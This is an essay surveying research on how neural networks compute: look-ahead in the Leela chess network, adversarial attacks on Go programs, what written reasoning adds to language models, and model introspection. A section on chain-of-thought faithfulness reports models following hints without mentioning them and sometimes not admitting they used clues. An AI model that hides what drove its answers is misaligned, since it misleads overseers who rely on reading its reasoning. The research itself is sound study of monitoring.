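A network could choose well in one pass by responding to patterns on the board, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once, or by using look-ahead, meaning information about later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues searched for look-ahead in an earlier Leela policy network. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to study.

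The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network didn't, so that the remaining puzzles were less likely to be solvable with simple patterns. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal values for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

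Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching to replace Leela's numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. At layer 10, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. The same replacement on the most influential of the 61 squares that weren't part of the test would lower it only to about 37%.

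The second test concerned how information travels between squares. One attention head often carried it from the later square back to the earlier one, here from h4 to g6. That link is one of 4,096 numbers in the head. Setting it to zero lowered the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles, while removing the other 4,095 links did much less. Other heads connect squares that a rook, bishop or knight could move between. When the later move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing on what a rook could do from its new square. They did the same for bishops and knights. This lowered the right move's probability at least as much in 60% of the puzzles they used, but blocking the heads for the wrong piece had little effect.

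Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's second move from the network's numbers before the first move was played. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but weaker evidence that it works them out. A player who recognises a standard combination can have its last move in mind without working through the moves before it. The test with the rook heads is the best evidence of more than recognition, because Leela's first move depended on what the rook could do after a later one. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they don't know what procedure the network uses.

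Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, which is the player's own fourth. The signs of look-ahead got weaker with distance, and a probe could only just detect the seventh move. The head that carried information back from the third move also did so from the fifth. Its behavior depended on how the squares in the sequence were related, for example on whether the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it seemed to respond to the same relations at different points in the line. Using one mechanism for several steps is more like calculating than remembering each combination separately.

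Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Interfering with the square for a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

One result fits poorly with the idea that Leela calculates. Calculating requires considering the opponent's replies, but interfering with the squares for those replies had no clear effect of its own. Probes could still find some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious in these puzzles. Cruz concludes that the tests can't settle whether Leela plans or does "sophisticated pattern matching".

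### Right answers that Leela drops

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. The choices improved with depth, from a playing rating of about 1,000 in the middle layers to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 at the end.

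In some puzzles, though, the right move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the last one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, selecting them in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

Reading out a choice from every layer gives the network many chances to find the right move by luck. To guard against this, Sandmann and colleagues included a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% when shown the position where that move is played. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the player's second move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. In one example, cutting the single link between the two squares lowered the right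 move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the original 5.8% came largely from look-ahead.

Leela has a separate output that estimates who is winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, that output gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

In 87.3% of the puzzles where Leela dropped the right move, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's choices would affect things like the safety of the player's king and the threats on each side. The earlier layers favoured attack, while the later ones increasingly favoured safety.

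They tested whether this shift was responsible by *steering* the network, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers. The pattern, added near the end of the network, made Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

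This is good evidence that a preference for safe play pushes out right answers, but steering may not have brought back a lost answer in all of the 71.7%. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved. Steering makes Leela play more aggressively, which tends to work in puzzles, so Leela would probably have solved some of the forgotten puzzles even if no earlier layer had found the answer.

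Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training examples on the forgotten puzzles. The search visited the right move most in 99.4% of them, so training on these puzzles would have favoured the solution over the safe move. Leela's training had probably never included positions quite like them, and a preference for safe moves that is usually sensible carried over to cases where it was wrong. Even so, play is about 600 points stronger with the last layer than without it.

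In these puzzles, then, Leela partly works out the answer, and a heuristic outweighs it. Dreyfus's chess player did things in the opposite order.

### A checkmate in one move

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) examines a position in which the newer Leela network split most of its probability among three moves. White could checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but Leela gave this move only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to a different capture with the queen.

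Like the researchers who traced addition in Claude, Lin and colleagues translated the network's activity into simpler features and changed some of them. The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects it. When they strongly suppressed the features that carried this information, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. A nearby black rook doesn't guard h7, but when they copied a signal for "the rook guards this square" onto h7, the probability fell to 9.3%. So the network represented two of the facts that make the move checkmate, and its choice depended on them.

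The problem seemed to come from White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. When Lin and colleagues suppressed the feature that represents this pawn, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. They conclude that Leela gave too much weight to defence, as it did in the forgotten puzzles. The pawn clearly affects the probability, but their explanation of how is less certain, because changing the features they propose as links altered the probabilities by only a few percentage points.

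Such failures are very rare, and the same network solved 99.9% of mates in one in Miłosz and colleagues' test. But a program that tried each legal move and checked whether the king could escape would never miss one. By the rules of chess, the pawn on g2 makes no difference to whether the queen's move is checkmate. If the pawn changes Leela's answer this much, Leela is not simply applying the rule.

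### Groups that any amateur could count

In Go, players capture a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. When the players are racing to capture each other's groups, they can often tell who will win the race by counting the empty points around each group. Amateurs learn to do this early.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how some of the strongest Go programs misjudged groups that formed a ring. An opponent could gradually surround the ring while the program missed easy chances to save it. Programs trained to look for weaknesses found this attack, and people could copy it. One of the researchers, an expert player, beat KataGo, a leading program, even when it searched with 100,000 visits per move. The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against another strong program, and beat it once after giving it a nine-stone head start.

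The search didn't prevent these losses because it depends on the network. It uses the network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore and the network's values to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe in each of these positions, examining thousands of them won't reveal the danger unless the search reaches the capture. Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles are easier to correct, and Sandmann and colleagues found that enough search recovered the solutions. A sacrifice in chess often leads to a clear advantage within a few moves, so the search can reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

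KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not remove it. A new attack won 56% of its games against an updated version that searched 65,536 visits per move. A different type of network had the weakness too. The new attacks used rings with different shapes inside, but these differences hardly matter to good play, and people handle them easily because anyone who can count empty points doesn't need to have seen every kind of ring. The repeated failures suggest that the networks had learned to recognise more examples of the danger without learning a rule that covers them all.

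### Zeroing in and counting out

AlphaZero's design closely resembles Dreyfus's description of a chess player, who first zeroes in on something promising and then counts out the moves. Dreyfus was right that good chess takes more than searching through moves, and programs improved greatly when they got better at choosing what to search. But AlphaZero zeroes in with a neural network, which works by multiplying and adding. The success of these programs therefore supports his distinction between zeroing in and counting out, but not the idea that computers can't zero in.

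It is harder to say whether the two differ *in kind*, because Leela's network seems to do a little counting out as part of zeroing in. Dreyfus argued against this possibility in people because he saw no reason for a player to count twice. But a player with both kinds of look-ahead could have good reason to use both. Leela's internal look-ahead is good enough to help find a sacrifice, but it fades within a few moves, and adding a search still makes Leela much stronger. This shows only that a fast process can include some look-ahead, not that it does so in people.

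Dreyfus could reply that this look-ahead isn't counting out. The network doesn't go through positions one after another, and the opponent's replies seem to play little direct part. Lin and colleagues found that the features behind Leela's two most likely moves overlapped by only about 7% on average, which suggests that Leela assesses the moves largely in parallel. I think Dreyfus would be partly right. The tests show that later moves influence the first one, but not that Leela derives the first move from them by a rule that would work in any position. The missed checkmate suggests that no such rule controls its choice.

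The pawn on g2 affected how Leela processed h7, much as Dreyfus thought distant pieces affect how a player sees one corner of the board. But Lin and colleagues could isolate the pawn's contribution and suppress it while leaving the rest of the position alone. That fits Simon's idea that a player builds an impression from parts better than the Dreyfus brothers' idea that the impression is an unanalysable whole.

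## Does writing out the steps make a language model calculate?

Chess programs get extra steps from an outside search that calls the network repeatedly. A language model can get them by writing, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. It can work out 6 × 347 on one line and use the result several lines later, much as people do on paper. But the answer may not have come from the written working. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried a 1 when it had added by another method, and longer working could mislead in the same way.

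### Why one pass runs out of steps

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks whose attention heads move information between positions in the text. Within one pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A step that depends on another step's result must happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers.

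*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit with a task in which order matters. A dodecahedron, a solid with 12 identical faces, has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. The network gets a list of these rotations and has to name the single rotation with the same effect as doing them all in order. Keeping track of the result so far solves the task, but counting how often each rotation appears does not.

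Small networks that answered without writing anything could follow only the start of a long list of rotations. Those with two layers could follow about 8, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. They could follow more rotations than they had layers, probably because one layer can combine many neighbouring groups of rotations at once, just as a knockout tournament for eight players needs only three rounds.

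Networks that wrote down the result after every rotation got every answer right, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. In this task, accuracy clearly depended on the content of the written steps. Networks that wrote down only some of the results did no better than guessing. Their training may explain this, since a four-layer network can follow about 30 rotations in one pass.

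### What written steps add in theory

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do.

| Written steps allowed | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to the logarithm of the input's length | At most slightly more |
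| In proportion to the input's length | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, such as the dodecahedron task |
| Up to a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square | Exactly those that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps of this kind |

The proof of the last two rows makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarises the method. Each new token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved, so the text takes the place of the tape. To find what is on the current square of the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last time the machine was on that square, and reads what it wrote there.

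These results assume that the numbers inside the network get slightly more precise as the text gets longer. The proofs that written steps help also assume an idealised form of attention, which is split equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. They show that suitable weights exist but do not show that training would find them.

The limits also depend partly on conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has ruled out that fixed-depth circuits of the relevant kind can solve every problem in the table's last row. Most computer scientists would be very surprised if they could.

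Multiplication, unlike some problems, does not seem to need written steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that fixed-depth circuits can add and multiply. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) shows that they can even produce every partial product and carry in a long multiplication.

The carries in an addition can all be worked out at the same time, although each seems to depend on the one before. In 4,527 + 3,475, the thousands column receives a carry because the units add up to 12 and the two columns in between each add up to 9. A machine can check for this kind of pattern at every column without first working out the other carries. Multiplication needs a more elaborate method, but it can also be done in parallel.

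Training doesn't usually produce such a method. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), standard transformers that learn to multiply fail almost completely on longer numbers, and making them bigger doesn't help.

*The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (Baliga and Kim, 2026) proves that transformers need written working to multiply long numbers if each attention head can pick out only a few positions in the text. The amount of working they need is proportional to the numbers' length. With much less, their chance of getting a random product right shrinks exponentially as the numbers grow. The theorem doesn't apply to commercial models, because they use ordinary attention, which blends information from every position.

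### A long multiplication, line by line

Here is the working for 347 × 86.

| Step | From memory | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 × 4, plus 4 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 × 3, plus 2 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 8 × 7 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 × 4, plus 5 | 37 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 × 3, plus 3 | 27 | 27 | none |

The first three rows give 2,082. The last three give 2,776, which becomes 27,760 because the 8 stands for 80. Adding 2,082 and 27,760 column by column gives 29,842.

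Each row needs two digits and a carry from 0 to 8, so there are only 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 possible rows. A model could memorise them all, or recognise each one by its similarity to rows in its training text. Working through the rows is still a calculation if the model always takes the right digits, brings forward the right carry and moves to the right column, because those rules work for numbers of any length.

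A language model can learn each step of written multiplication and still get most complete multiplications wrong. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a small version of Llama 3.2 to multiply by writing out the steps. They first taught it the separate operations, such as multiplying two digits, picking out a digit and joining digits together, and it got at least 99% of each right. They then trained it on complete written multiplications of a four- to six-digit number by a single digit, and it got 42.1% of new ones right. A model trained only on the complete multiplications got 13.5% right.

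Most of the failures must have come from putting the steps together, because errors in the separate operations are too rare to explain the gap. Multiplying a five-digit number takes about 20 operations, so at 99% accuracy on each, about 82% of the products should be correct (0.99^20). The model recognised the steps better than it followed the rule connecting them. It also often stopped before the end, so a program had to keep prompting it to continue.

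### Does the answer come from the steps?

A model can write a correct calculation and still have reached the answer another way. To test for this, He and colleagues removed the working and asked four open reasoning models for immediate answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On a harder set from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, one of the models lost 82 points. So for most of the problems they had solved, the models couldn't produce the answer without the working.

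Shuffling the sentences in the written steps changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as deleting the steps entirely. By the end, the model seems mainly to find the sentence that states the answer and copy it. The model may still have needed the earlier sentences to write that one.

The written steps matter less on easier questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict two large models' final answers from their internal activity. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before another language model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved gradually. For one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, it improved at nearly the same rate as that of the other language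 model reading the text. Stopping the models once the probes were confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, even on hard problems, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's answer had changed for the last time. But the last change can be identified only in hindsight. The model may have used some of the later tokens to check its answer, and could have changed it as a result, as when a student rechecks a sum that turns out to be right.

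### What models leave out

Another kind of experiment tests whether the written steps mention something that affected the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

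*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Across models, the share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint that had changed its answer ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates depend on the classification method, though. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

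The answer a user reads can leave out even more than the reasoning before it does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, while in only 0.5% the answer mentioned it but the reasoning did not.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chains of thought as explanations of what a model did. Of the 42 medical AI papers in its sample, 16 do this. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving something out is not the same as misdescribing it. A short text can't include everything that happened in billions of multiplications. They sampled many chains for each question. For one small model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint was close to 90%.

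That shows that the model could mention the hint, but not that the other chains were accurate summaries. With hints hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, extra attempts hardly helped. But none of these hints required any working. A model can follow "the answer is A" within a single pass, so it doesn't need to write the hint down.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, took mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues took work to decipher. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase, which comes to 4,056.

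METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't have used the clue without writing out steps. Only three of these runs plausibly contained neither the steps nor a mention of the clue. The models didn't always admit to using a clue, and one might have claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream, but they still wrote out the steps from the clue to the answer. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models, which often followed simple hints without saying so but seldom followed hints that needed computation.

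METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. But we would expect this pattern from the limit on layers, because when an answer depends on more steps than a model can do in one pass, it has to write the intermediate results in the text.

### Explaining a method without being able to use it

*Comprehension Without Competence* argues that the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out is built into language models. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and used the same two numbers as its example, this time putting them in the right order. The paper proposes that this happens because training treats "how do you multiply?" and "what is 56 × 76?" as separate pieces of text to continue, so learning to answer the first doesn't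 teach a model to answer the second.

The main evidence comes from Llama 2, an older model. Its internal activity on instructions for 250 arithmetic problems clustered apart from its activity on the same problems written as equations. But instructions and equations look very different as text, so they would probably form separate clusters even if the model used the same mechanism for both. The paper also argues that a single pass can't multiply because multiplying requires carries in sequence, but the parallel method shows that it doesn't.

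Reasoning models are a harder test for the argument. The paper predicted that the problem would persist across model families and sizes, but the 2026 models Mohsenvand tested multiplied long numbers without a mistake. A chain of thought also lets explanations affect what the model does, because an instruction the model has written is part of the input to every later pass.

The argument still has some force when a model answers straight away, and when a task takes an unfamiliar form, such as Yan and colleagues' sums with letters instead of digits.

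### The dispute over growing puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

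The models did well on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with a few disks, but failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. One model made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that its training data contained few river crossings of that size. On their interpretation, the models don't follow general procedures even when they write out their reasoning.

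Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, published a reply with three objections:

- The long solutions didn't fit within the models' limits on output.
- Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the test counted them as failures.
- When asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of moves, the models did well even with 15 disks.

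The first objection is right only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk tower would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But a ten-disk tower needs only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. The second objection is right, though the models also failed on river crossings that have solutions.

Small slips may explain more of the collapse. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right, it will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks (255 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and 2% with twelve (4,095 moves). Its accuracy on each move stays the same, even though the results look like a sudden loss of ability. Small slips would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains little from reading it again. They don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

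Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their program gave a small language model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and took repeated votes on each move before going on to the next. The model did little more than recognise the right move each time, while the program kept the steps in order.

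### Handing over the sum

Many language models can avoid long calculations by sending them to a calculator or by writing a program for a computer to run. Ben Slama and Armetta tried the first approach and found that its success rate on simple tasks was often 100%, though it had trouble when one request depended on the result of another. They also object that the model doesn't learn to carry out the algorithm itself.

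For 347 × 86, the calculator does the calculating. The model has to work out that the user's question calls for multiplication, find the two numbers and copy them correctly. If it sends 374 × 86 by mistake, the calculator correctly returns 32,164 for that input, and the user gets a wrong answer because of the model's copying error.

People use calculators too, and we still say that a shopkeeper who used one worked out the bill. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if they rely on it as others rely on their brains. By that standard, a calculator that is always available could be part of the system that calculates. But that system is the model together with the calculator, so saying that it calculates doesn't establish what the model could do alone.

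The written steps in a chain of thought are outside the network, as a calculator is, because they exist only in the text. But the network produces every one of those steps, and it produces none of the steps inside a calculator.

Writing a program falls between the two. A program for the Tower of Hanoi states a rule that covers any number of disks, and the computer carries it out. If the model designed the rule, it did the part of the work that a mathematician would usually take credit for. But this program is a short, standard textbook exercise, so the model may only have remembered it. Lawsen used the result to defend the models, but *Comprehension Without Competence* cites it as further evidence that they can write down procedures they can't reliably carry out.

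## Can a system recognise its own state?

Chatbots make statements about themselves. A chatbot asked about an obscure footballer might write "I'm not sure" or "I know that name", and it could do so for at least three reasons. The network might contain a signal that differs between names that appeared often in its training data and names that didn't, and this signal might produce the statement. The chatbot might instead draw on its own earlier output, such as two different birth dates it gave for the footballer, which remain in the text it processes as it continues writing. Or it might write "I'm not sure" because people usually write that about obscure footballers, regardless of what is happening inside the network.

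The words are the same each time, so to find out whether they come from an internal signal, researchers have to change the signal while keeping the text unchanged.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active for only one group. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

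Changing these features changed what the models did. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also decline a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The features seem to work partly by controlling attention to the name in later layers, which normally retrieve the facts about it.

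Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. The name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch this circuit off, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features anyway, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

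The same thing can happen without interference if a name is familiar but the model doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. This took much larger changes than occur naturally, so the circuit they found is probably only part of the explanation.

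"Recognise" fits the network's response to the *name* well in the process sense, because the response depends on familiarity rather than derivation. It often fits in the success sense too, since the name Michael Jordan did appear in the training text. But recognising a name is different from recognising that one knows the answer. The network seems to treat the first as a sign of the second, like someone who says they know who wrote a novel because the title is familiar.

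The signal also has little influence on a model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features shifted its answers only slightly. Whether Gemma declined a question was therefore a better guide to the signal than its direct answers about what it knew.

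Another Gemma model had a feature related to mistakes. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the feature's activation distinguished the two about 73% of the time. The feature was also active for sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it may represent things being unknown in general rather than the model's own uncertainty in particular.

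### Predicting one's own answers

Another sort of self-knowledge is knowing what one would do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour, which suggests that each model had some source of information about itself beyond those records.

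*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation. A model may predict itself better than a differently trained model does because similar models predict each other well, and a model is most similar to itself. Once the researchers allowed for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using tests designed to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer. It reports that leading models do have special access to their own tendencies, though success on one task doesn't carry over easily to another.

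Even if the advantage is real, "recognise" may be the wrong word for the process. Suppose a model has to say whether its answer to 347 × 86 would be even. It could start producing the answer internally and check the last digit, much as people recite a poem in their heads to find out whether they still know it. The success sense of "recognise" fits better, since a model that reliably predicts its answers this way has arguably come to know something about itself, although this is knowledge of what it would do rather than of its current state.

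### What an outsider could also tell

People usually know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain why it matters for language models. A model's report about itself is much less interesting if anyone who read the same text could have made it.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a weaker standard, under which a report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected that this is too easy to satisfy. They tested whether models could report their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks among the likely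 tokens. A high temperature tends to produce strange text, so a model can read what it has written and guess that its temperature is high. If the guess is accurate, it meets the weaker standard, because the temperature helped to cause it.

But the models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models' temperatures. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. A model that passes only the weaker test may recognise strange text in the process sense. If its judgement is correct, it may even know its temperature, but only by inferring it from the text it produced.

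### An idea placed in the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised an experiment in which the text does not reveal the state the model is asked to detect. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity when the prompt asked about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represented bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation, which explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one.

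A response counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected thought before writing the word for it, and then named the right idea. The order matters because the injection also makes the word more likely to appear in the output. In one failure, the model wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters" and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres, which it could have inferred from its own sentence.

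At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they were not simply making it more agreeable.

A "yes" from this model is much stronger evidence than a "no". In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, we would expect about 20 correct detections and 180 other responses. If all 180 were denials, only 100 of them, or 56%, would be right.

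In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model used its earlier state without being asked to look for anything. Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the idea of bread into the model's activity before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the idea afterwards had no such effect. The model seems to compare the word with what it had been about to say, which is close to recognition in the process sense. When the intention was planted, though, the model doesn't recognise its own intention in the success sense.

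### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the injection experiment with models whose weights are public and looked for the mechanism. The table compares Lindsey's result with their results for Gemma 3 27B. To score a hit, Claude had to name the idea, but Gemma only had to detect an injection.

| Model | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
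| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma after chat training | about 39% | 0% |
| The same, with injections half as strong | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before chat training, Gemma reported detecting an injected thought about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its reports carried no information about whether a thought had been injected. In another model, for which every stage of training is public, the ability to distinguish the two cases appeared when training began to compare better answers with worse ones. Training the model only to imitate good answers had not produced it.

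After chat training, the mechanism resembles the one for names. Some features promote the answer "no" by default. A very large number of others each respond weakly to some kind of disturbance, and together they can switch the default off. Returning the strongest "no" features to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Adding up many weak signals looks more like what Selfridge's letter-reading demons do than like long multiplication. But the process sense of "recognise" fits only loosely, because the models' training presumably included no injections. They seem to detect that something is abnormal rather than match it to something familiar.

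### Detecting something odd

It is also unclear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the idea behind it. Macar and colleagues traced detecting the disturbance and naming the idea to largely different layers. Naming the idea is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because adding a pattern for "bread" to a network makes it more likely to produce the word "bread" anyway.

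Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, pointed out that the network's state in Lindsey's trials was unusual only when somebody had tampered with it, so a model that detected anything unusual would score as well as one that detected tampering. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards an idea. Four models with public weights often reported tampering in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference.

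The models Singh and colleagues tested may therefore recognise that *something is unusual*, but they don't reliably recognise that *someone has altered their activity*. A birdwatcher who can't tell quetzals from decoys has the same problem, but nobody notices until there are decoys around. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can change those models' internal activity.

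Singh and colleagues also doubt that accurate detection is enough for introspection. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the network's total activity passed a certain level. It might be right every time, but we wouldn't call it introspection, just as we wouldn't say a smoke alarm understands fire. They want evidence that the network represents its state as its own.

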